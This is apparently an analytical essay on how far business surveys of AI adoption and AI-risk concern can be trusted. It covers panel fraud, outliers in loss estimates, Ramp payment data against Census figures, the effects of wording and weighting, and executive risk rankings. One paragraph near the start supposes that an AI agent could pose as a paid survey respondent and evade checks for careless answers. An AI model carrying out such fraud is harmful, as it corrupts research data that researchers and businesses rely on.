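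Buyers had little chance of noticing the fraud because the conspirators mixed real answers with false ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs". David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had bought data from Op4G for a project on mindfulness, and an FBI agent told him that there was no way to know how badly the fraud had affected it. Victorson's team collected all the data again. The numbers changed slightly and the main findings held, but this doesn't show that the findings of other affected studies would hold too.

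The ants were people whom the companies had to recruit and pay. An AI agent that can fill in a web form could do the same work more cheaply. It could follow the same instructions about screener answers and time per survey, and it could write plausible replies to open questions, so checks for rushed or careless answers might not catch it. Telephone checks like the Atlanta Fed's would make this kind of fraud much harder.

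False answers can shift a percentage by no more than their share of the sample, but they can shift an average in dollars by any amount. If a fifth of the sample is false, and 70 per cent of genuine respondents are concerned while 90 per cent of the false ones say they are, the published figure will be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74 per cent instead of 70.

### How one answer can dominate an estimate of losses

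Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined this problem in estimates of what cybercrime costs. The two Microsoft researchers started from the way that survey teams scale up their results:

estimated total loss = (N ÷ n) × sum of reported losses

If a team surveys 1,000 people (n) to represent a population of 200 million (N), each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

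Errors in reported losses do not cancel out, because respondents can overstate a loss without limit but cannot report one below zero. In a 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission, analysts discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. One of the two respondents had claimed a loss of $999,999 from "theft of intellectual property", which is not identity theft.

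False answers distort estimates more when the event is rare. If 1 per cent of people have suffered a certain crime and another 1 per cent invent a loss from it, half of the apparent victims are false, and a larger survey will not correct the error. Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the respondent in the middle. A large gap means that a few answers account for most of the total. In one set of internet crime complaints, they found that the average was 9.7 times the median. They advise readers to discard estimates that do not show how concentrated the losses are.

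EY's figures on AI losses are an obvious case to check. In autumn 2025, EY reported that 99 per cent of 975 executives, all at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, said their company had lost money because of AI-related risks. EY "conservatively" estimated the average loss at $4.4 million per affected company and the total across the sample at $4.3 billion. The national results come from far fewer respondents, with 30 in Singapore (EY, 2025) and 100 in the United Kingdom, where EY (2025) put the average loss at $3.9 million.

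Suppose one respondent types an extra zero and reports a loss of $200 million instead of $20 million, while everyone else's losses average $4.4 million.

| Number of respondents | Average loss with the error | Share of the total from the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30, as in Singapore | $10.9 million | 61% |
| 100, as in the United Kingdom | $6.4 million | 31% |
| 975, the full sample | $4.6 million | 4% |

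The error would more than double a national average based on 30 companies but hardly change the global one. EY did not scale up its average, but if an analyst applied it to 10,000 large companies, the same false $200 million would add about $2 billion to the estimated total.

Two features of EY's results suggest that outliers are not their main weakness. EY reported that 64 per cent of respondents had losses above $1 million, so the median was above $1 million and the average was less than 4.4 times the median. Losses were much less concentrated than in the crime complaints. EY also reported results for companies that lost more than $10 million, so respondents may have picked a range instead of typing an amount. If they did, one false answer could at most move a company into the top range, and the average would depend on the value EY assigned to each range. If a fifth of companies were in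 a range of "more than $10 million", counting each as $20 million instead of $10 million would add $2 million to the average.

What respondents counted as a "loss" is a bigger worry. The most common problems EY's respondents reported were breaches of AI regulations (57 per cent), harm to sustainability goals (55 per cent) and biased output (53 per cent). An executive can look up a fine, but would have to guess what a missed sustainability goal cost and how much of that cost was due to AI. Florêncio and Herley warn that vague categories encourage people to include experiences the survey team did not have in mind.

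McKinsey's 2026 trust survey adds to the doubt. Roughly 8 per cent of organisations in it reported AI incidents, whereas 99 per cent of those in EY's survey reported losses. EY surveyed larger companies, and the two firms may have asked about different periods, but a gap this large suggests that they were counting different things.

Press coverage broadened EY's findings and reported them less precisely. Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) opened with the claim that nearly every large company that had introduced AI had lost money, although EY had surveyed fewer than a thousand executives responsible for AI. It also put the combined losses at $4.4 billion, but EY's own article gives a total of $4.3 billion and an average of $4.4 million.

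### Replies to the sceptics

Sponsors are unlikely to fabricate survey results. A security company like Darktrace, which has nearly 10,000 customers, would risk losing the trust its sales depend on, and in the Op4G case the clients were the victims. Concern for reputation is much less likely to prevent flattering choices, such as a generous definition of "concerned", because customers are unlikely to leave a vendor over them.

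Some surveys are also fairly open about their sponsors and methods. CyberEdge's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) lists its vendor sponsors by tier and includes a methodology section. When a dozen vendors with different products share the cost, no single product is likely to shape the questions, but all the vendors benefit if readers conclude that threats are growing. Florêncio and Herley would give no weight to a survey that does not disclose its method. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), a security writer who had co-written a book dismissing such surveys as evidence still tried to make "a small exception".

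Repeated questions provide a further defence of the figures, because a biased figure can still show a trend. If respondents always overstate their concern by 20 points, a true rise from 50 to 60 per cent will appear as a rise from 70 to 80, and the 10-point change will still be correct. One such trend in Darktrace's survey does little for the sponsor's case. The share of security professionals who felt unprepared for AI-driven attacks was 46 per cent, almost the same as the 45 per cent a year earlier, even though the press release describes those attacks as accelerating.

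EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports the fifth wave of a survey of senior US decision-makers. In the fourth wave, 63 per cent of respondents at organisations investing in AI expected to become more transparent with customers about its use, up from 55 per cent a year before (EY, 2025). With about 500 respondents in each wave, random error alone would rarely produce an eight-point rise. But promising transparency makes a company look good, and the pressure to promise it may have grown during the year. If Allen is right that the pressure on reports of AI use has changed direction, analysts cannot assume that the bias in other answers has stayed constant.

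Darktrace's figure of 92 per cent is also too high to show much of an increase, since it can rise by at most eight percentage points however much more worried security staff become. The share of executives who were very or extremely concerned, 47 per cent, would be more useful to follow from year to year.

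## The view that plans, use and payments are better evidence than worries

Some economists and statisticians would set concern questions aside and look at what companies do. Their objection applies even when sponsors don't slant their surveys and respondents answer honestly. Researchers can later check a company's stated plans against what it did, but no later event can disprove a head of security's answer that they are very concerned about AI agents. A year without incidents might mean that the worry was excessive, that it led to good precautions, or that the company was lucky.

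Checkable answers also allow a forecaster to correct for past errors. If the share of companies planning to use AI had exceeded the share that later used it by three percentage points in several survey rounds, the forecaster could subtract three points from the next figure. A forecaster can't correct a figure such as "76 per cent are worried" in this way.

Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, calls the BTOS plan question an underappreciated feature of the survey, because the share of businesses expecting to use AI turned upwards about six months before actual use did. Goldschlag has a stake in the survey, because he co-wrote the Census Bureau's own chapter on the subject with Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*.

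Asking companies about both their use of AI and their plans can also identify those that are giving it up. When the bureau published early results, Fortune (2024) reported that around 14 per cent of the businesses then using AI did not expect to continue. The bureau's researchers thought some of them might be experimenting. A survey of concerns cannot distinguish an experiment from lasting use.

### How Ramp counts payments

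A use question still depends on a respondent who knows the answer. Payment records do not. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly AI Index based on payments by more than 85,000 American businesses. Its software reads merchant names and the individual lines of receipts and bills to find spending on AI subscriptions, models and tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill use. Ramp then calculates:

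adoption rate = businesses with an AI payment in the month ÷ businesses in the sample

A business that buys one cheap subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) reported a rate of 46.6 per cent in December 2025. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that it had reached 56.8 per cent by October 2026.

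### The dispute with the Census Bureau

When it launched the index in April 2025, Ramp (2025) accused the US government of "vastly underreporting AI adoption". At the time, the BTOS asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services. Ramp objected that a software company might not know how to answer, and that the question left out finance, sales and customer service, where companies use AI heavily.

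The bureau's own interviews supported both complaints. Some respondents thought the question did not apply to them because they did not think their business produced anything. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. Independent economists agree that measurement was the main problem. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) considers whether workers were hiding their AI use from employers or companies were in denial about it, and concludes that the way the survey asked explains most of the low figure.

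Goldschlag judges the old question less harshly, describing it as restrictive. That is a fair defence where a business used AI only for its tax records, since it was not using AI in production, but the defence does not cover respondents who misunderstood the question.

Ramp was right about the wording, but the wording explains only a small part of the gap. The broader question that the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025 raised its figure by about eight points, to 18 per cent, but that was still nearly 30 points below Ramp's. Differences in the mix of industries cannot explain the rest. In September 2026 the lowest rate among the seven sectors that Ramp publishes was 33.0 per cent, in accommodation and food, so no weighting of those sectors could bring the average down to the national rate of 19.8 per cent that the bureau reported in May.

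Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of business that chooses Ramp. A restaurant that uses new financial software may well be keener on AI than one that doesn't. Ramp conceded at the launch that this was "a fair criticism". The two measures also differ, since Ramp looks for a payment during a month and the bureau asks about use during two weeks.

Ramp goes too far when it treats surveys in general as prone to underreporting. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78 per cent of US firms in the central banks' survey of executives used AI, well above Ramp's rate at the time. The figure is high partly because the panel includes large firms. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares McKinsey, Ramp and Census figures and warns that a difference between them is not evidence that one is wrong.

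### Weaknesses of the index

Ramp thinks it underestimates AI use because it cannot see free tools or employees' personal accounts. For example, only 4.3 per cent of businesses paid Google for AI in December 2025, but many others had its Gemini model at no extra charge with their office software. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that Ramp's figures leave out AI features built into other software. Payments can also overstate use, because a company may pay for subscriptions that its staff rarely open.

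More than half of the businesses in Ramp's sample paid for AI in September. The St. Louis Fed, which now republishes Ramp's data, incorrectly described them in an article as "more than half of all businesses."

The adoption rate is also a poor measure of how much companies use AI. Kharazian reports that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from firms on Ramp. In October the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median firm among the top 1 per cent spent about $10,200. The adoption rate would stay the same if a few of the largest customers halved their use, although AI companies would notice immediately.

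Spending figures have a different problem. McElheran (2018), in *Economic Measurement of AI*, warned that the size of an investment may stop being informative as the technology gets cheaper, and this has since happened. Between late September and late October 2026, weekly spending on tokens by a group of Ramp's customers rose by 8.9 per cent, while the number of tokens rose by 37.1 per cent, so the average price must have fallen by about a fifth (1.089 ÷ 1.371 ≈ 0.79). An analyst who looked only at dollars would have missed most of the growth in use.

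Ramp also changes its method. In the summer of 2025 it reported a small fall in adoption. A month later, Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) announced a revised model that captured more kinds of AI spending. The revision may well have been an improvement, but a company that looks harder for missing payments after a disappointing month than after a good one will bias its trend upwards. Ramp changed the method again in June 2026.

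Ramp also has a commercial interest, since it sells software for managing AI spending and gains if companies think everyone is buying AI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the June relaunch announcement, said the share of businesses using AI "is rapidly approaching 100%". The index rose 12.1 points to 55.9 per cent in the year to September, and at that pace would take more than three and a half years to reach 100. But Ramp often publishes results that are awkward for AI enthusiasts, including slowing adoption and weak spending growth outside technology and finance.

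### Usage records and job postings

Usage records can show how companies use AI as well as whether they pay for it. Stevens and Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used them to test whether AI agents now work around the clock without people. If they did, each day would account for about 14 per cent of the week's tokens. Sunday's share was 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 per cent share of card transactions. Stevens and Kharazian conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

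The data are better evidence that people start agents' tasks than that people supervise them. An employee could give an agent a task on Tuesday morning and not look at it again until the evening, and all the tokens would still fall on a working day. The records also come only from customers of Ramp's token-management product, whom Ramp does not consider representative. Even so, they provide evidence of how quickly companies are handing work to agents, which no concern survey could do.

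Other companies hold similar records. Okta, which manages employees' log-ins, has charted the number of enterprise accounts for the ten biggest AI applications from June 2022 to June 2026. It sets the highest monthly number for any application at 100, so readers can compare growth between applications but can't tell how many companies use them. AI developers' usage data would cover much more. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes combining such data with official surveys in an index of generative AI use by sector and region.

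Job postings are a more indirect record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes rising demand for AI skills across sectors. An advertisement has a date and takes the employer some effort, so it is better evidence of intent than a ticked box on a survey. But a company can buy a chatbot subscription without hiring anyone, or advertise a job it never fills.

### AI risk in company filings

Company filings look like behavioural evidence because they are dated public documents and a false one can lead to prosecution. US public companies must describe their most significant risks every year in Form 10-K. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in 2025 filings available by 15 August, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure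 of AI Risks Surges* (April 2026) put the figure at 83 per cent. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) points out that the 72 per cent figure was based on a broad definition of AI that included robotics and automation.

Companies' risk disclosures are more like answers to survey questions about concern than like payments. A company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit if the risk materialises, while adding a paragraph takes almost no effort. US law also protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, if they gave meaningful warnings. The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), from a law firm that represents shareholders, stresses that the warnings must be specific to qualify.

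Companies also copy one another when they write these warnings. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (National Law Review, 2025) calls the drafting "inherently defensive" and says that comparison with peers often influences it. A partner at the law firm Goodwin says in *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* (2025) that "Companies risk being the outlier if not mentioning AI". Once most large companies include a warning, leaving it out is harder to explain than including it. Lawyers then choose the safe answer, which resembles social desirability bias in surveys.

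The AI risk warnings in companies' 10-K filings are a poor guide to whether a company is deploying AI itself. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 filings and found that 43 per cent of companies mentioned AI among their risks for 2024. Twenty-six per cent of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may fear competitors or criminals who use AI, so their warnings may still be meaningful.

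In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used an AI model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the UK. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 per cent did so substantively, by describing how the harm could arise and giving concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company's statement that it had set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law. A forecaster of spending on safeguards should count statements like that one and ignore the rest. Only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had already caused, whereas 99 per cent of executives told EY that their companies had lost money.

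### What records of behaviour leave out

Defenders of concern questions can reply that payments and use show what happened, but not what companies decided against or what would have changed their minds. Suppose two banks pay for a staff chatbot, and one of them had also planned an AI agent to approve loans but dropped it after a risk review. Ramp would count both banks as adopters, and its payment data would not include the abandoned agent.

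The same problem arises with companies that don't pay for AI. A restaurant may have no use for it, while a clinic may want it badly but fear for its patients' privacy. Both count as non-adopters, although a good privacy tool might persuade the clinic to adopt AI and wouldn't change the restaurant's decision. McElheran similarly argued that aggregate statistics cannot identify what hinders the use of AI within firms.

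Payment data can show that firms' use of AI has changed without showing why. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that AI spending per employee among the top 1 per cent of firms fell by 9.7 per cent in August, and suggested summer holidays and lower prices as causes. The most advanced models' share of tokens had also dropped, from a peak of 53 per cent to 45 per cent, and businesses told Ramp that some of them had made cheaper models the default for all staff. The payments showed the change, but Ramp needed its customers' explanations to know that the reason was cost rather than, say, fear of a data leak.

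## How the sample and the wording change the number

Payment records show what companies bought but seldom why, so forecasters still have to ask people. The answers depend on the wording and on who receives the questionnaire. Researchers know most about these effects for questions about AI use, because the Census Bureau changed the wording of its questions partway through a long-running survey.

### The Census Bureau's new question

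In November 2025 the BTOS question changed from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use "in any of its business functions". Goldschlag reports that the share answering yes rose from 10 per cent in September to 17.3 per cent in November.

Businesses were not adopting AI fast enough to explain the 7.3-point rise. Under the old wording, by Allen's calculation, the rate had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, or about 0.3 points a month. Two months at that pace would account for less than one point, which leaves more than six for the new wording. The St. Louis Fed calls the change a natural experiment. A controlled experiment would have sent the two versions to random halves of the sample in the same two weeks, removing the need to estimate growth between surveys.

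According to the bureau document that Ramp quotes, test interviews had shown that the old question missed AI used for project management and research and AI tools built into ordinary software, as well as the hiring and accounting uses already mentioned. These are common uses. The St. Louis Fed reports that only about 21 per cent of European companies that use AI use it in production, while 35 per cent use it in marketing and sales. Bonney and colleagues found that 52 per cent of American businesses with AI used it in sales and marketing.

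The effect differed widely between industries. Of the five large industries Allen compared, professional services had the smallest proportional increase, at 47 per cent, and manufacturing had the largest, at 159 per cent. In percentage points, however, the rate rose more in professional services (10.6 points) than in manufacturing (7.5 points). These figures imply that the rate rose from about 23 to 33 per cent in professional services and from about 5 to 12 per cent in manufacturing.

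The likely reason is that the old wording suited some industries better than others. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI uses it to produce its service, so it could always answer yes. A furniture maker that writes its advertisements with AI had to answer no until the wording changed in November. Professional services seemed to use AI at nearly five times the rate of manufacturing under the old wording, but at less than three times the rate under the new one.

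The 159 per cent increase is also sensitive to small errors because the starting rate was so low. Goldschlag puts the standard error of a sector's rate in a single survey round at one to three percentage points. Allen averages four rounds, which reduces the error, but if the old manufacturing rate had been one percentage point higher, the increase would have been about 114 per cent.

Changing the question also broke the series. A Census economist told Ramp's Ara Kharazian that they had opposed the change because it would leave the bureau unable to track growth since 2023. Multiplying the old figures by 1.73, the ratio of the two national rates, does not repair the break, because the ratio differs by sector. It would put manufacturing at 8 per cent instead of 12, and professional services at 39 per cent instead of 33.

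### Counting companies or counting workers

Two analysts can take the same answers to the same question and publish very different averages. In both cases they divide companies into size classes and calculate:

average rate = sum over size classes of (weight of the class × share of the class using AI)

A firm-weighted average weights each class by its share of companies, and an employment-weighted average weights it by its share of workers. The example below uses Allen's weights for the United States. The adoption rates for the two larger classes come from Grundy and Breaux, and the rates for the smaller ones, 18 and 25 per cent, are illustrative.

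| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted average | Points added to employment-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 18% | 17.1 | 4.8 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
| **Average** | | | | **about 19%** | **about 31%** |

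Companies with 250 or more employees add 0.3 points to the firm-weighted average and 20.8 points to the employment-weighted one. Both averages are close to the real survey's results. Bonney and colleagues report that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment. The lower figure is more useful to a vendor that hopes to sell one inexpensive subscription to every business, and the higher figure to a vendor that charges by the employee.

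The Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted figure for November 2025 was 78 per cent. Allen thinks the gap between 18 and 78 exists mainly because the two surveys have different samples and count different things. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32, which leaves 46 of the 60 percentage points unexplained. In the example above, the employment-weighted average would reach only 66 per cent even if every company with 250 or more employees used AI.

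The larger companies in the Atlanta Fed's sample do not fully explain the gap either. When each company in the sample counts once, the bank's published rate is 69.4 per cent, according to Allen. That rate would be about 27 per cent if companies of each size used AI at the rates in the table. The two surveys must therefore have found different rates for companies of the same size.

Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey chose from a list of technologies, while the Census Bureau asked a single question with a few examples. A factory manager might tick "robotics" on the list but not think of the factory's robots as AI when answering the Census question. However, the list cannot fully explain the gap between the two surveys' results, because the Atlanta Fed's employment-weighted rate for large language models alone was about 54 per cent, well above the Census figure of 32 per cent for AI of any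 kind.

Differences in who answers may explain more of the gap. Executives on the Atlanta Fed's panel probably know more about their company's AI than some of the people who fill in the Census form, and they may feel more pressure to report using it. But even if every company that answered "Do not know" used AI, the firm-weighted Census rate would reach only 28 or 29 per cent. Allen also suggests that businesses may still take the Census question to mean substantial use, as the bureau originally intended, and leave out an employee's occasional experiment. Companies willing to join a monthly panel may also use more AI. The published figures are not enough to divide the remaining 46 points among these causes.

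Wording matters even when the sample stays the same. In the Census supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, while 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. Some firms had only one kind of use, so a question that covered both would produce a higher rate than either.

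The employment-weighted rate of 78 per cent is the share of workers employed at companies that use AI somewhere, and many of those workers may never use it themselves. Allen reports that in the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, about 41 per cent of the workforce used generative AI for work in November 2025. Allen treats the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI at work.

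Large companies are also more likely to count as users, as Allen points out, because they have more people who might use AI. Suppose one worker in a hundred uses it, and these workers are spread at random across companies. The chance of finding at least one user is about 5 per cent at a company with five employees (1 − 0.99⁵) and 92 per cent at a company with 250. Some of the difference between large and small companies would therefore appear even if their workers were equally likely to use AI.

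### American and European questions

Official surveys used to suggest that European companies were ahead of American ones in adopting AI, although surveys of workers found more use in the United States. The St. Louis Fed traced the contradiction to differences in the questions. In the survey that Eurostat coordinates, companies see a list of eight technologies, such as speech and image recognition, and say whether they use any of them for any business purpose, whereas the Census Bureau was still asking only about AI use in production.

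The European survey also asks what companies use AI for, so the St. Louis Fed could compare the United States and the EU on production alone. Limiting the comparison to production reversed the order and put the United States ahead. In early 2025 about 7 per cent of American companies used AI in production, against an EU average of about 4 per cent. Only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States.

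The St. Louis Fed then estimated what a European-style question would have found in America. Across Europe, use for any purpose was about five times as common as use in production. Applying the European pattern to the American figure of 7 per cent gave 34 per cent, about the same as the Netherlands. But when the Census Bureau broadened its question later that year, it measured 17 per cent. By then the old measure had reached 10 per cent, for which the European pattern would have implied 45 per cent.

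The projection missed by a wide margin, so the two questions must have differed in more than the word "producing". The European survey leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, but the St. Louis Fed found that excluding them from the BTOS made little difference. The Fed suspects the list of technologies explains the gap, since the Census Bureau found higher rates when its supplements asked about more technologies or more business functions.

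The estimate may also have missed because American companies interpreted "production" more broadly than European ones. The European questionnaire lists marketing and accounting as well as production, so companies have little reason to stretch the term. The American question offered no such alternatives, so a consultancy that used AI only to write proposals may have counted that as producing a service. If many companies did so, the old American figure already included some use outside production, and multiplying it by five counted that use again. Under either explanation, a ratio from one questionnaire is a poor way to convert results from another.

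### How the format changes a concern figure

Answers to questions about concern are harder to check because there is no record, such as an invoice, to compare them with. The format of the questions can still change the results a lot.

Suppose that, of 100 chief executives ranking the risks to their business, 20 put AI first, 40 second, 30 third and 10 lower. If a survey team asked them for the single biggest risk, 20 per cent would name AI. If it asked for the top two, 60 per cent would include AI, and if it asked for the top three, as BCG does, 90 per cent would. All three figures describe the same opinions, and any of them could appear in a headline as the share of chief executives who call AI "a top risk".

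Rating scales give a better idea of how strong a worry is, provided that the sponsor publishes the scale and the cut-off. An executive who rates each risk from "minor" to "severe" can call all of them severe, or none.

The list of risks in a survey also affects the answers. People are more likely to report a risk when they see it listed than when they have to think of it themselves, and they cannot tick one that isn't listed. More people choose broad items than narrow ones. The Conference Board, for example, offers chief executives "AI & new technology" as one item, so an executive who is worried about another new technology adds to the figure that newspapers report for AI.

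### The 60 per cent who supposedly ranked AI first

The Conference Board and the Business Council, an association of chief executives, survey the heads of large US companies every quarter. In February 2026 they surveyed 142 chief executives. The Conference Board's *US CEO Confidence* reported that AI and new technology had risen to the top of the respondents' list of risks to their industries, "just edging out geopolitical risks".

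Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* accurately reported that 60 per cent of chief executives identified AI or new technology as "a top concern". CIO Dive wrote that 60 per cent had ranked AI as the leading risk to their industry. But it also reported that AI was one point ahead of geopolitical instability and four points ahead of cyber risks, which makes the three shares 60, 59 and 56 per cent. These add up to 175 per cent, so the chief executives must have been able to name more than one risk.

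The share who considered AI the single biggest risk could be anything up to 60 per cent. The quarterly survey may have asked respondents to rate each risk rather than choose among them, since EconoTimes' *U.S. CEO Confidence Index Falls to 46 as Economic Outlook Weakens* (2026) relays a Conference Board statement that chief executives "rated" the main risks "with greater intensity" in the autumn. If so, 60 per cent could be the share who rated AI above some cut-off.

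AI also led geopolitics by only one or two chief executives, since 60 per cent of 142 is about 85 people and 59 per cent is about 84. Axios gives the same figures for geopolitics (59 per cent) and cyber (56 per cent) but dates them to the previous quarter, when AI was at 53 per cent. Either the two shares did not change or one of the outlets has the wrong date. The Conference Board described AI as "just edging out" geopolitics, which fits CIO Dive's version for February.

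### One sponsor, several figures for cyber risk

In the Conference Board's surveys, the share of chief executives who name cyber risk depends heavily on what else is on the list. In February 2026, 56 per cent called it a top risk to their industry, if CIO Dive's figures are right. In May the share was nearly two-thirds, according to Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Tumbled in Q2* (2026). Peck's *CEO confidence drops into negative territory* (2026) reports that in the autumn, 94 per cent of 131 chief executives named cybersecurity threats among their top AI-related concerns.

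The figures for fear of cyber attack in 2026 are not directly comparable, because the earlier question listed cyber risk alongside wars and recessions, and the later one listed it only alongside other dangers of AI. Some of the sharp rise between them may still be real, since Peck reports that concern over cybersecurity, AI and geopolitics all increased in the autumn. The Conference Board's own surveys also classify cyber risk differently. Its quarterly survey lists cyber and geopolitics as competing answers, but in its separate annual survey of executives, 54 per cent of US chief executives ranked cyberattacks as the top geopolitical threat for 2026, as Chain Store Age reported.

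The 94 per cent figure is probably the least useful to a seller of safety tooling, although it is the most tempting. Nearly everyone gives the same answer, so the seller cannot use it to tell likely customers from unlikely ones.

### My company or my industry

The quarterly survey asks about risks to the chief executive's industry rather than to the company. An executive may call AI a risk to the industry because they expect it to ruin slower competitors. Georgia CEO's *CEO Confidence Ticked Down to Further Below Neutral in Q4* (2025) reports that in the autumn of 2025 the top concern about adopting AI was losing competitive advantage to early adopters, at 43 per cent. This suggests that executives were thinking about this sort of competition.

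Expectations about AI also seem to depend on whether the question concerns the company or the industry. In the same survey, roughly 84 per cent of the chief executives thought AI was already fundamentally transforming more than half of the job roles in their organisation or would do so within five years. Nine per cent said this was already happening, 25 per cent expected it within two years and about half expected it in three to five years. Seven months later, 56 per cent of chief executives said that AI would not fundamentally transform their industry and would have only a moderate impact.

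The two groups of chief executives were not identical, and some may have changed their minds. Both answers can also be true, since most people at an insurance company could do their jobs in a new way while insurers went on selling the same policies. The question about job roles is more useful for forecasting how deeply companies will build AI into their work, because a chief executive knows more about the company's plans than about the future of the industry.

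### Who answers

Executives and the people who work with AI systems can view the same risks very differently. In one vendor's survey, 29 per cent of US executives said that AI risk was under control, compared with 7 per cent of practitioners. At those rates, the sponsor could raise the headline figure from about 9 per cent to about 27 per cent by changing the sample from nine-tenths practitioners to nine-tenths executives.

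Practitioners may be closer to the truth because they deal with failures that never reach the board. But they may see only the problems in their own part of the company, while executives know about controls elsewhere. The executives' answer could be more useful for forecasting spending, even if it is wrong, because executives approve budgets and practitioners who think the risk is out of control have to persuade them.

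Reports of AI use also vary with the respondent's role. In the European official survey, technology managers or senior technology staff answer for the whole company. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares their reports with face-to-face interviews of individual workers. The two sources mostly agreed where use was low, but in a smaller number of cases many workers reported using generative AI while companies reported only modest adoption. The paper attributes this gap to employees who had started using the tools informally. Technology managers who don't know about such use cannot report it and are unlikely to worry much about its risks.

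Senior leaders also expect larger productivity gains from AI and lower employment than workers do, according to Allen's summary of the central banks' research. A survey with more chief executives will therefore tend to show more optimism about what AI can do for the company, even if the technology has not changed.

### Trends that disagree

Surveys of AI concern have disagreed on whether it is rising or falling, although repeating a question should cancel out any constant bias. The shares of executives naming the main AI risks fell in BCG's 2026 survey. In the Conference Board's survey, the share naming AI rose from 53 per cent in the autumn of 2025 to 60 per cent in February.

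BCG's format may account for part of the disagreement. When every respondent names three risks, the shares always add up to 300 per cent. If the shares for the leading risks fall, the others must rise by the same amount, and the total cannot show whether overall concern has changed. If a survey offers ten risks, the average share is 30 per cent. If it adds two more the next year, the average must drop to 25 per cent, even if everyone is more worried than before. A fall in BCG's main concerns could mean that executives had begun to worry about a wider range of problems.

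The Conference Board's rise of seven points could be due to chance. With about 130 to 140 respondents in each quarter, random samples would often differ by that much. The 95 per cent margin of error on the change is about 12 points, or about 10 after adjusting for the respondents being more than a quarter of Fortune 500 chief executives. The margin could be smaller if many of the same people answered in both quarters.

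AI's rank has changed several times since then. It was third in autumn 2025, first in February 2026, and behind cyber risk and geopolitics in May. By August it was back above geopolitics, according to PYMNTS's *The Conference Board* (2026), and chief executives ranked it with cybersecurity at the top. A war or a jump in oil prices can push AI down the list without making anyone less worried about it. The share of respondents who rate the risk as severe would track concern about AI better than its rank does, as long as the sponsor kept the wording, the scale and the mix of respondents the same.

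## Does concern hold adoption back, or does it follow from use?

A rise in reported concern may mean that companies will slow their adoption of AI, but it could also result from adoption, since a company that settles insurance claims with AI has more to worry about than one that has never tried it. If concern restrains adoption, worried companies should adopt AI more slowly than similar companies that are not worried. If use causes concern, the heaviest users should be the most worried. Both effects can occur together, and they are hard to tell apart because most of these surveys report on each company only once.

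### Worry is more common where AI matters more

In the survey by Beasley and colleagues, 46 per cent of the 1,735 executives called AI a top-ten risk or another top concern for their organisation. The share was 69 per cent among the 453 executives who said that generative AI was "mostly" or "extensively" affecting their business model. Those 453 make up 26 per cent of the sample, so the rate among everyone else must have been about 38 per cent:

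(46 − 0.26 × 69) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 38

Suppose the affected share doubles to 52 per cent while the two rates of concern stay the same. Overall concern would then be

0.52 × 69 + 0.48 × 38 ≈ 54 per cent

Each ten-point rise in the share of affected organisations adds about three points to overall concern, even if concern among affected and unaffected organisations stays the same. A sponsor could therefore announce that fear of AI had jumped by eight points when neither group had become more worried.

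This calculation assumes that organisations become more worried once AI starts to affect them. But the first organisations it affected may have been more alert to risk all along, and a single survey cannot rule that out.

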